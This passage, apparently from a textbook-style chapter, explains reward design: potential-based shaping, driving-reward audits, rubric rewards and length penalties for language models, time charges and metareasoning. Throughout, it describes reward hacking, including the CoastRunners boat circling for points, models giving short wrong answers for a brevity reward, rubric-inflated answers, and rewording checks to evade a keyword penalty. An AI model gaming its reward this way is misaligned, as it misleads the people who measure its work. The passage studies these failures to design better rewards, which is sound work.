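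If the designers score progress towards a goal by giving the car credit for each fraction of the route it completes, with a full trip adding up to 1, the scores could fail to match passengers' preferences. Knox and colleagues show this by comparing two taxi services. One always drops its passengers halfway. The other takes them to the destination half the time and otherwise cancels before setting off. Both average 0.5, but most commuters would much rather have the service that sometimes cancels. The value of getting partway also depends on the passenger's plans, such as whether someone going to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or only wants a snack.

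Rewarding the agent only when it reaches the goal avoids this problem but makes learning difficult. A reinforcement learner begins by trying actions more or less at random, and until it reaches the goal, it has no evidence that any action was better than another. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that a learner whose initial estimates are too pessimistic can take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called *reward shaping*.

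These additions can change which behaviour scores best. Suppose a robot stands three squares from its goal. Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the run. To speed up learning, the designers pay 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. The robot can now step forward, step back and step forward again, earning 1 on every second step. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, doing this for ever is worth

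1 + *γ*² + *γ*⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − *γ*²) ≈ 50.3

Walking straight to the goal is worth only about 12.8, including the 10 for arriving. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loop is worth 5.3 and the direct path 10.8, so a designer who tested the robot at that setting would miss the fault.

An early learning agent found the same kind of loop on a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained it to balance and ride to a target. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not penalise it for riding away. They report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

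### A bonus that the agent cannot farm

The obvious repair is to charge for steps away from the goal as much as the agent earns for steps towards it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out the general form of this idea. The designers give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which could be minus the distance to the goal. For a step from *s* to *s*′, they then add the bonus

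F = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

To see why this works, consider a run through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ. Later bonuses count for less because of the discount factor, so the total is

[*γ*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + *γ*[*γ*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + *γ*²[*γ*Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The term *γ*Φ(*s*₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last, leaving

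*γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

If the run ends in a state with a potential of 0, the first of these terms is 0. If the run never ends, the term shrinks towards 0 as long as *γ* is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(*s*₀). The agent's actions don't affect where it started, so they don't affect the total bonus.

In the example with three squares, the potentials are −3 at the start, then −2, −1, and 0 at the goal. The table shows the value of each course of action with a discount factor of 0.99.

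| Course of action | Reward for arriving | Bonus of 1 per forward step | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 9.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 50.3 | 3.0 |

With the potential-based bonus, stepping forward adds 1.02 and stepping back subtracts 0.97. A round trip still gains about 0.06 after discounting, but repeating it forever adds up to only 3, the same as the bonus for walking straight to the goal. The choice between the two therefore depends on the reward for reaching the goal.

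The argument also holds from any point in a run. The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action available in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the ranking of the actions does not change. Near-optimal behaviour therefore stays near-optimal too. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, may make a worse course of action the best one, unless the designers know more about the environment.

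### What potential-based shaping leaves unsolved

The designers still have to choose the potential. The ideal choice for each state is the total reward that the best possible agent would collect from there, but designers who knew that would already have solved the task, so in practice they use an estimate. One experiment in the 1999 paper used a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners, where each move went as intended 80% of the time and gave a reward of −1. The potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves. Ng, Harada and Russell report that potentials of this kind can reduce learning time substantially.

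A poor estimate can have the opposite effect. Wiewiora studied Q-learning, a common algorithm that keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. He proved that adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ(*s*) added to its estimates for each state, and stated without a full proof that the result extends to related algorithms. The potential therefore amounts to an initial guess about how good each state is. A bad guess doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can make the learner take much longer to find it.

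If the designers stop every run after 20 steps and leave the final state with its ordinary potential, the term *γ*ⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) no longer disappears, and the agent gets more reward by finishing in a state with a high potential. Klassen therefore requires the final state to have a potential of 0 when there is no discounting.

The most important limitation is that the method preserves whatever the original reward favours, including its mistakes. The best-known example of such a mistake comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course, not by advancing around it. They had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three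 targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI trained the agent on the game's own score, which gave points for hitting targets but no direct reward for moving around the course. DeepMind (2020) presents the result as a failure of reward shaping, in which a bonus for hitting targets changed the best course of action. That description would fit if the true reward were for finishing quickly and the targets were meant only as guidance. Turning the target points into a potential-based bonus would have stopped the circling but left the agent no reason to race. The designers wanted it to finish, so they would have had to add a reward for finishing.

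### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving to see how well researchers were designing composite rewards. The sample included every such paper they could find from leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus several from driving venues. For ten of the papers, they tried to reconstruct the full reward function, usually by writing to the authors. Only one of the ten had fully described its rewards, discount factor, time step length and conditions for ending a run.

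At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping rewards. They rewarded the car for behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight, and one penalised changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Eight of these papers were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed whether shaping would change the best behaviour.

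Knox and colleagues then tested the trade-offs that the weights implied. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough information to score both, and seven of those scored the crashing car higher. In those seven, the rewards for driving outweighed the penalty for the collision.

A second test used the logic of the standard gamble to find the chance of success at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked. Suppose a route is 1 km long, progress along it earns 10 points in total, and a collision deducts 50. A parked car scores 0, a completed trip scores 10, and a crash halfway scores 5 − 50 = −45. The two options are equal when 10*p* = 45(1 − *p*), which gives a success rate *p* of 9/11, or nine completed trips for every two crashes. Those eleven trips cover 10 km, so under this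 reward function, driving scores better than staying parked for any car that averages more than 5 km per collision. The function passes the first test, since a crash scores below staying parked, but its standard of safety is absurdly low.

None of the nine published functions required safer driving than that of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues roughly estimated. Under the strictest function, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would still have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.

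Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties small. If the penalty is large, a learner that drives badly at first may correctly determine that standing still is its best option, and then it never practises. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty as an explicit shaping device and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Both approaches require designers to decide what the true value is, and the papers contained little evidence that any had done so.

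The weights instead came from trial and error. For eight papers, the researchers explained how they had chosen them. In every case they had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched it drive and adjusted the function until satisfied. This probably removed the most obvious loopholes, since Knox and colleagues found no car driving in circles. But it also fits the weights to one learning algorithm and one length of training, so they may fail under other conditions. The audit covered research papers, not commercial vehicles, and deciding what counts as shaping took some judgement. The comparison between crashing and staying parked depends much less on judgement, because it follows from the published numbers and the researchers' replies.

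### Rubrics for language models

Developers who train language models on open-ended tasks face the same design problem. No program can check whether medical advice or an essay is good, so they write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and have another language model, the *judge*, grade responses against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares two ways of turning these grades into a reward. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge considers the whole rubric and gives a single score. Developers then don't have to tune the weights, but they also have no formula that shows how much one criterion counts relative to another.

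Explicit aggregation has a scaling problem when the judge gives graded scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured how much a judge's average score for a criterion rises when a response really meets it. If the rise is 20 for one criterion and 5 for another, the first has four times the influence, even though both have the same weight. Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same rise mostly made the rankings worse, even though Fan and colleagues used the correct answers to do it, which developers would not normally have. On one dataset, the share of groups of responses that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because criteria with a small rise often have noisy scores, and rescaling amplifies the noise too. Limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better.

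In these experiments, the correct ranking ordered responses by the number of criteria they met. The experiments therefore tested how accurately a reward reproduces an equally weighted sum, but not whether a sum is the right way to combine the criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that for medical advice it is not. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a weighted sum of rubric criteria and scored it in two ways. *Coverage* used the same kind of detailed rubric as the training. *Appropriateness* used criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly told the user to seek emergency care.

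| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the sum, the model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case. A reminder to drink water can add as much to the sum as the decision to send someone to hospital, and is far easier to produce. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

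Their remedy, ProRubric, replaces part of the sum with a product. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, and a group adds its weight to the reward only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. Suppose a group contains two easy criteria that the model meets 90% of the time and a hard one that it meets 10% of the time. If these chances are independent, a small increase in the chance of meeting the hard criterion raises the expected reward nine times as much as the same increase for an easy one. In a sum with equal weights, both increases would raise the expected reward equally.

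There is fairly good evidence that the sum was at fault. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. The evidence that grouping is the best replacement is weaker. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, about as much as ProRubric, and both left the model well below its untrained level. Even under ProRubric, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 2.2 points, the same amount that naming an extra item added. A language model, not a clinician, applied the appropriateness criteria. The problem also varies by subject. When judging without a rubric, two models preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but both preferred the trained model's writing.

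Other work from 2026 uses gates or models dependencies between criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) marks some criteria as essential and sets the whole reward to 0 if a response fails one of them or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of agents that use software tools, gives a penalty score to any dimension in which the agent breaks a strict rule. A weighted average then combines the scores for all dimensions, so good scores elsewhere can offset some of the penalty. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a plain sum ignores dependencies between criteria. For example, a response should get little credit for explaining a dose if it named the wrong drug. The paper represents these dependencies in a probabilistic graph and computes the weighted reward from the adjusted probabilities.

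No way of combining the criteria helps if the judge misapplies them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures such errors by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses every 20 training steps and counting the criteria that only the training judge accepts. But *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that accurate judging is not enough. Strong judges using the rubric scored its trained model above the original, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared answers without the rubric, because training had worsened qualities that the rubric did not mention, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

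## Charging the agent for time and computation

The designers of the delivery robot charge it 2 points for every minute before the parcel arrives. The size of this charge affects which route the robot takes and whether it attempts the delivery. If the charge also applies to planning time, it determines how long the robot should plan before setting off.

### What a minute costs

If the charge is *c* points per minute, route A, which takes 10 minutes and always works, is worth 100 − 10*c*. Route B, which takes 6 minutes and fails one time in ten, is worth 0.9 × (100 − 6*c*), or 90 − 5.4*c*. At 2 points a minute, route A is slightly better. Above about 2.17 points a minute (10 ÷ 4.6), the robot switches to route B. Above about 16.7 points (90 ÷ 5.4), even route B is worth less than 0, the score for failure, so the best plan is to abandon the delivery.

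These thresholds depend on the designers charging for time only if the parcel arrives. If they also charged for the six minutes of a failed trip, route B would be worth 90 − 6*c*, and the thresholds would move to 2.5 and 15.

A charge for time can also change how much danger an agent accepts. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, shows this with a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. An exit in the top right corner pays 1 point, and another exit directly below it costs 1 point. A wall blocks one of the squares in the middle. Each move goes the intended way 80% of the time and slips to the left or right 10% of the time each, so an agent walking past the bad exit may fall into it. The best behaviour depends on the charge for each step:

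| Charge per step | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (each step earns points) | Avoid both exits and stay in the grid for ever |
| 0 to 0.0221 | Take no risk, even if this means bumping into walls many times |
| 0.04 | Take the long way round, with a small risk in two squares |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk falling into the bad one |
| Above 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |

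The odd-looking second row makes sense in the square between the wall and the bad exit because an agent that walks into the wall can only slip up or down. It eventually leaves the square without any chance of falling into the exit.

The same square explains the last row, because it is one step from the bad exit and two from the good one. If moves never slipped, leaving by the bad exit would score −*c* − 1 and leaving by the good one would score −2*c* + 1, so the bad exit would be better once the penalty per step, *c*, exceeded 2 points. Slips reduce the longer route's expected score, which lowers this threshold.

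Two of the chapter's thresholds are slightly off. Solving the equations for the best policy gives about 0.45 instead of 0.4278, and about 1.65 instead of 1.6284. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) repeats the chapter's thresholds, but its diagram for the highest charge still shows an agent beside the bad exit heading towards the good one. At 2 points a step, that plan is worth about −3.9, while leaving by the bad exit is worth about −3.6.

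The penalty for the bad exit is the same in every row. Designers who raise the charge for time to make an agent faster may therefore also make it more reckless, unless they raise the penalties for accidents too.

### Deadlines and discounting

A constant charge assumes that every minute of delay does the same harm. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian give the everyday examples of keeping a taxi waiting and consulting a lawyer. They add that a constant charge can only be an approximation, because utilities have a finite range and the total charge would eventually exceed it. The delivery robot's total charge does so after 50 minutes.

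With a *deadline*, by contrast, acting early is worth no more than acting late, as long as both beat the deadline, and acting after it achieves nothing. The best action depends on how much time is left. In the grid world, an agent in the third square of the bottom row can reach the good exit in three moves if it walks past the bad one. It must take that route if it has only three steps left, but with 100 steps left it can turn back and go the long way round.

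Often the agent doesn't know when the deadline will come. Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads the addresses on letters and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. They consider three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is certain to come after ten seconds, the 7-second procedure is best. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in those ten seconds, the 7-second procedure has a 30% chance of finishing and an average quality of 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 50% chance and averages 0.25. Running all three in order, quickest first, also averages 0.25, but it leaves the machine without an answer only if the deadline comes in the first two seconds.

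Another way to express urgency is *discounting*, which multiplies the value of a reward by a factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, for each step the agent has to wait. *Making Complex Decisions* compares *γ* to an interest rate of 1/*γ* − 1, so a discount factor of 0.95 per year corresponds to interest of about 5.3%. Gao interprets a factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance that the next step never comes.

Discounting also lets an agent that can run forever compare its plans. Without it, two plans may both earn an infinite total, and the agent cannot compare them. With a discount factor *γ* below 1 and no reward larger than R, the total can never exceed R / (1 − *γ*). For a maximum reward of 1 and a factor of 0.99, the limit is 100. *Making Complex Decisions* also gives a justification based on consistency. The chapter states that if an agent that prefers one future to another starting tomorrow would also prefer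 it starting today, its utility for a sequence of states must be either a plain or a discounted sum of rewards.

A discount and a charge per minute can lead to different decisions. If the delivery robot received 100 points on arrival and discounted them by *γ* per minute, route A would be worth 100*γ*¹⁰ and route B would be worth 90*γ*⁶. The robot would switch to B when *γ*⁴ fell below 0.9, which happens when *γ* is below about 0.974. But it would never abandon the delivery, because a discounted reward shrinks towards 0 without becoming negative.

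Discounting also makes later harms count for less. Suppose the robot could save time by leaving a gate open, which would cause 50 points of damage an hour later. With a discount factor of 0.974 per minute, the robot would count this damage as only about 10 points. Designers who choose a discount factor to make an agent hurry should therefore check how much it reduces the weight of delayed harms.

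### The value of thinking longer

So far, the robot has chosen its route instantly. A real machine needs time to calculate, which delays the parcel. In 1952, the statistician I. J. Good described two standards of rationality. *Type I* rationality requires an agent to reason in line with the axioms of decision theory, however much time and computation that takes. *Type II* rationality takes the time and computation spent on reasoning into account.

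Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, developed the second standard into a method for controlling a program. They split the overall value of the agent's situation, which they call its *comprehensive utility*, into two parts. The *object-level utility* is the value of the result, such as a medical recommendation. The *inference-related cost* is the value lost in obtaining that result, for example through delay or memory use. Horvitz had proposed this split in 1987 in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. His list of costs also included a doctor's inability to understand why a machine made its recommendation.

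The *expected value of computation* (EVC) is the change in comprehensive utility that the agent can expect from computing further. When the two parts simply add up, it is

EVC = [Σ P(*v*′ | *r*′) × *u*ₒ(*v*′) − *u*ₒ(*v*)] − [*u*ᵢ(*r*′) − *u*ᵢ(*r*)], summed over all possible results *v*′

Here *v* describes the current result and *r* describes the resources used so far, while *v*′ and *r*′ describe the result and the resources used after more computation. The object-level utility is *u*ₒ, and the inference-related cost is *u*ᵢ. The first bracket is the expected improvement in the result, and the second is the extra inference-related cost. The agent has to average over possible results because it does not know in advance what the computation will find.

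Horvitz and colleagues apply the formula to a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in respiratory failure or only in mild distress. If she is in failure and doctors don't put her on a ventilator, she may have a cardiac arrest. If they ventilate her needlessly, weaning her off may take a long time, and she could catch pneumonia in the meantime. A program can estimate the probability of failure from a network of medical facts, but the estimate takes time, and any delay makes treatment less effective if she needs it.

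The decision depends on whether the probability of failure is above a threshold. Suppose ventilating her needlessly would lose 20 points and ventilating her when she needs it would gain 60. Treatment is worthwhile if the probability is above 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%. If a delay halved the gain to 30 points, the threshold would rise to 20 / (20 + 30), or 40%.

The program calculates upper and lower limits for the probability, which get closer together as it runs. On the computer that Horvitz and colleagues used, the gap typically halved every 36 seconds. After 72 seconds, the limits might be 45% and 70%. With the thresholds in this example, the program could stop there, because any probability in that range leads to the same decision. Finishing the calculation could take nearly half an hour, since one way of splitting the network produced 144 smaller problems, at about 12 seconds each.

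Horvitz and colleagues found that in sample cases the program could settle the decision well before it finished calculating, which shows that a rough answer can be worth more than a precise one that arrives later. They used a test network with estimated utilities, so the results don't show how the method would perform with patients.

### When to stop planning

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this idea into a general stopping rule. In Liu's (1999) summary in *Rational Metareasoning*, the agent keeps performing the most valuable computation until every remaining one has a negative value, then takes the action that currently looks best. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the utility lost to the time it takes. A computation is therefore not worth running if it takes too long or if its result could not change what the agent does.

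Suppose the delivery robot can study the map before it leaves. One minute of planning reduces route B's failure rate from 10% to 2%, and a second minute reduces it to 1%. Planning time counts towards the delivery time at 2 points a minute.

| Planning | Best route | Total minutes | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 10 | 80 |
| One minute | B | 7 | 0.98 × 86 = 84.28 |
| Two minutes | B | 8 | 0.99 × 84 = 83.16 |

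The robot should plan for one minute and then take route B. Without counting the planning time, the first minute raises the expected utility from 80 to 86.24. Counting the time subtracts 1.96 points, because the 2-point deduction applies only in the 98% of cases where the robot delivers the parcel. The net gain is 4.28. The second minute adds only 0.88 and subtracts 2 points, for a net loss of 1.12.

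The best amount of planning changes with the price of time, as the best route did:

| Charge per minute | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Below 0.48 | Take route A without planning |
| 0.48 to 0.94 | Plan for two minutes, then take route B |
| 0.94 to 5.5 | Plan for one minute, then take route B |
| 5.5 to 16.7 | Take route B without planning |
| Above 16.7 | Abandon the delivery |

Planning doesn't help the robot here if the penalty for time is very small, because it already has a slow route that always works, or if the penalty is very large, because planning itself takes too much time.

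Many programs use a simple version of the stopping rule that evaluates each computation as if it were the last one before acting. This avoids the need to predict long sequences of computations, but it gives the wrong answer in the second row. At 0.6 points a minute, route A is worth 94 points. One minute of planning would reduce this to about 93.9, so the robot would not start, even though two minutes would raise it to about 94.2. The rule misses computations that help only in combination. The loss here is tiny, but it could be large if the early steps of a calculation revealed nothing by themselves.

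### Deciding how long to think

To apply the stopping rule, the robot has to predict what another minute of planning would achieve. The prediction also takes time, so the robot could first work out whether it is worth making. That calculation takes time too, and the series of such calculations has no natural end.

Reasoning about reasoning, or *metareasoning*, can take more time and computation than its benefit justifies. Lieder, Callaway and colleagues (*Learning to select computations*, 2017) observe that choosing computations optimally is itself intractable, meaning the work grows too fast for any real computer. Horvitz and Breese (*Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, 1990) studied how an agent should divide its resources between metareasoning and the problem it is solving.

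An agent can reduce the time and computation that metareasoning takes during a task by doing most of it in advance. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that a program could use its idle time to measure how quickly its methods improve their answers, and then look up the results when time is short. Lieder and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to estimate which computations are worth running. Their method relies on two bounds that are easier to calculate than the value of a computation itself. The lower bound is the computation's value if the agent acts immediately afterwards, and the upper bound is the value of knowing everything relevant.

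Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking which program the designers should install, not which calculation the agent should run next. They call an agent *bounded-optimal* if no other program that its machine can run would have a higher expected utility. In symbols, the best program is

*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, M, E), over all programs *l* that the machine M can run

V(*l*, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when machine M runs program *l* in the range of environments E. Because V depends on the agent's behaviour over time, slow thinking lowers it without a separate penalty for computation. Metareasoning is worth including only if it raises V.

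Tournament chess shows how bounded optimality differs from *perfect rationality*, which requires the best possible action at every moment. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian note that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, which would lose the game on time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. So a bounded-optimal chess program exists, although nobody knows which one it is.

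Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program in simpler cases. If an agent chooses from a fixed list of decision procedures and the charge per second is constant, it should run the procedure with the highest decision quality minus total time charge. For the three procedures described earlier, a charge of 0.05 per second leaves net values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.35, so the agent should run the slowest. This result assumes the designers know how long each procedure takes and how good its decisions are. For most tasks, designers have to search for a good program without a guarantee of finding the best.

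### Length penalties for reasoning models

Developers of language models face a similar trade-off. A *reasoning model* writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each *token* (a word or part of a word) takes computing time and delays the answer. Developers therefore often include a penalty for length in the training reward. The finished model does not have to calculate the value of continuing, because training has already adjusted how long it tends to reason. This is closer to the search for a bounded-optimal program than to Horvitz's method.

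*Length Value Model* (2026) describes a common form of the reward:

R = R_task − *α*L

R_task is the reward for solving the task, L is the length of the response, and *α* is the penalty per token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and *α* is 0.0001. Another 2,000 tokens then subtract 0.2 points, so they are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points.

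This reward can make guessing the best strategy. Suppose a model can answer a hard question correctly 90% of the time using 8,000 tokens, or 30% of the time using 100 tokens. The careful answer has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, while the guess has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29. An answer that takes more than 10,000 tokens scores below 0 even if it is correct, so the model would do better to give up immediately, as the delivery robot would when the penalty for time was too high. *HMPO* (2026) warns that models can exploit a simple length penalty by producing very short wrong answers to collect the reward for brevity.

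Many newer reward functions therefore charge for length only when the answer is correct. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a coding agent with 4 billion parameters, uses this rule for runs that solve the task:

R = 1 if *n* ≤ *N*

R = 1 − *α* ln(*n*/*N*) if *n* > *N*

Here *n* is the number of tokens the agent writes, and *N* is a free allowance. Because of the logarithm, each doubling beyond the allowance adds the same penalty, about 0.07 if *α* is 0.1. Failed runs get no reward for being short. A run that solves the task but reaches a limit on tokens, turns or time earns 0.5.

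The count includes the agent's reasoning and its instructions to software tools, but not the tools' output. The penalty therefore covers only some of the time and computation that a run uses. An agent can start a slow test with a short command, and the waiting time affects the reward only if the run reaches the time limit.

*HMPO* multiplies a score for accuracy by a score for brevity, so a wrong answer earns 0 however short it is. Multiplying also reduces the point for accuracy when a correct answer is long, whereas adding the two scores would leave that point intact.

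The free allowance in *FrogNano* removes any reward for shortening an answer that is already within the limit. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), which concerns models that reason about video, uses a similar design. A response within its target length gets the full length reward, and the reward falls steadily as the response goes further over the target. The paper argues that rewarding every reduction in length would encourage a model to cut too much.

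### Adjusting the charge to the problem

A single allowance may be generous for simple arithmetic and far too small for a difficult proof. *ERR+* (2026) therefore compares the length of each answer with the lengths of other answers that the model gives to the same prompt. It first calculates how far an answer is from the average length:

*z* = (length − average length) / standard deviation

It then passes this number through a curve that limits the bonus for short answers and the penalty for long ones, which keeps one extremely long answer from dominating the comparison. Incorrect answers don't earn a bonus for being short.

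Comparing answers in this way can treat a small difference in length almost the same as a large one. Two correct answers of 990 and 1,010 tokens are each one standard deviation from their average, as are two of 500 and 1,500 tokens, so both pairs produce almost exactly the same bonus and penalty. The comparison also has no minimum length. As the model's answers get shorter, the average falls, and correct answers below it still earn a bonus.

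Other methods use accuracy to set the length penalty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the Adaptive Length Penalty, which tests the model several times on each prompt. It treats prompts the model solves more often as easier and penalizes length more on them. *APR* (2026) describes two alternatives. A-DLP sets the penalty by comparing the model's accuracy with that of a reference model. ShorterBetter uses the shortest correct answer in a group as the target length, so a lucky guess could set a target too short for working the problem out.

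*Length Value Model* predicts how much more the model will write, so training can assess each token as well as the total length. This gives the model more precise feedback about where it spent too long. The feedback can take the form of a potential-based bonus, but such a bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so developers who want shorter answers to score best must include an actual penalty for length.

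### Savings and lost checks

In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), penalizing the total length of each solution shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average. The paper also compares ways of distributing the penalty over the steps of a solution to a mathematics problem.

A fixed penalty for every step badly reduced accuracy on hard tests such as the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, because, according to the paper, it discouraged the deeper reasoning these problems require. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps worked better, averaging 53.4% accuracy and 4,676 tokens. The paper's own method, SWAP, reached the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens, about 25% fewer. This shows that the distribution of a penalty can matter as well as its size, but it does not show how many fewer tokens SWAP uses than a model trained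 without any penalty.

A model can also learn to skip useful checks when the reward function penalises extra tokens only in correct answers. Under *FrogNano*'s formula, with an *α* of 0.1 and a free allowance of 2,000 tokens, a model that gets 90% of a set of problems right using 2,000 tokens has an expected reward of 0.90. Suppose that checking its work takes another 2,000 tokens and raises its accuracy to 95%. The reward for each correct answer drops to about 0.93, so the expected reward falls to 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.88. Training on this reward would favour a model that skipped the check, even though the check halves the number of errors. The check would increase the expected reward only if it raised accuracy to nearly 97%.

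Some methods directly penalize a model for checking its work. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalizes *reflection tokens*, words that suggest the model is reconsidering its work. It counts these tokens by matching keywords and adds a separate penalty for total length. It adjusts the reflection penalty to the complexity of each problem, which it estimates from the same count.

A keyword count is an imperfect measure of wasted effort, because a sentence containing a keyword may point out a serious mistake or only repeat an earlier check. A model could also avoid part of the charge by rewording its checks. The separate length charge limits how much it could gain this way, but also applies to useful checks.

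*APR* makes a related criticism, that penalties on whole answers do not distinguish repetition from necessary reasoning and so risk removing both. The obvious remedy is to penalise only the redundant parts. The survey of reward models describes one such method, DeCS, which treats the shortest stretch of reasoning that reaches the correct answer as necessary and penalises redundant reasoning beyond it.

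The difficulty is that only the training procedure has access to the correct answer. Suppose a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, and checking corrects half of the errors. The check looks redundant whenever the first answer was right, but the model cannot tell in advance which cases these are, so a penalty that discourages checking in them may discourage it in the others too. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much time and computation it takes and how much harm the corrected errors would have done.

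The penalties described here adjust to length, accuracy or signs of difficulty, but not to the harm a mistake would cause. Converting a drug dose between units is easy, and a model may get it right almost every time. The Adaptive Length Penalty would therefore heavily penalise extra reasoning, including checking the decimal point. In Horvitz's framework, the possible harm to the patient would count towards the value of that check. Developers who want a trained model to account for this harm have to include it in the reward, for example by penalising a wrong dose more heavily than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

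## How optimising an imperfect measure goes wrong

A measure can become less reliable once training optimises for it, as when a length penalty leads a model to skip useful checks. Economists and social scientists described the same pattern in human institutions long before anyone trained a language model.

### From Goodhart's remark to Goodhart's law

The original remark comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in bank accounts. If it restricts those accounts to restrain spending, banks and their customers have a reason to move money into forms that the figures don't include, and spending then tracks the measured amount less closely.

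*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the later wording to Keith Hoskin, who reformulated the remark in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997. Strathern was writing about audits of British universities, and her version is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is much broader than Goodhart's, which concerned statistical relationships that policymakers try to use as policy tools.

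The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea, arguably earlier. He warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. None of these writers gave a formal statement, so "Goodhart's law" came to cover several kinds of failure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four.

### Four mechanisms

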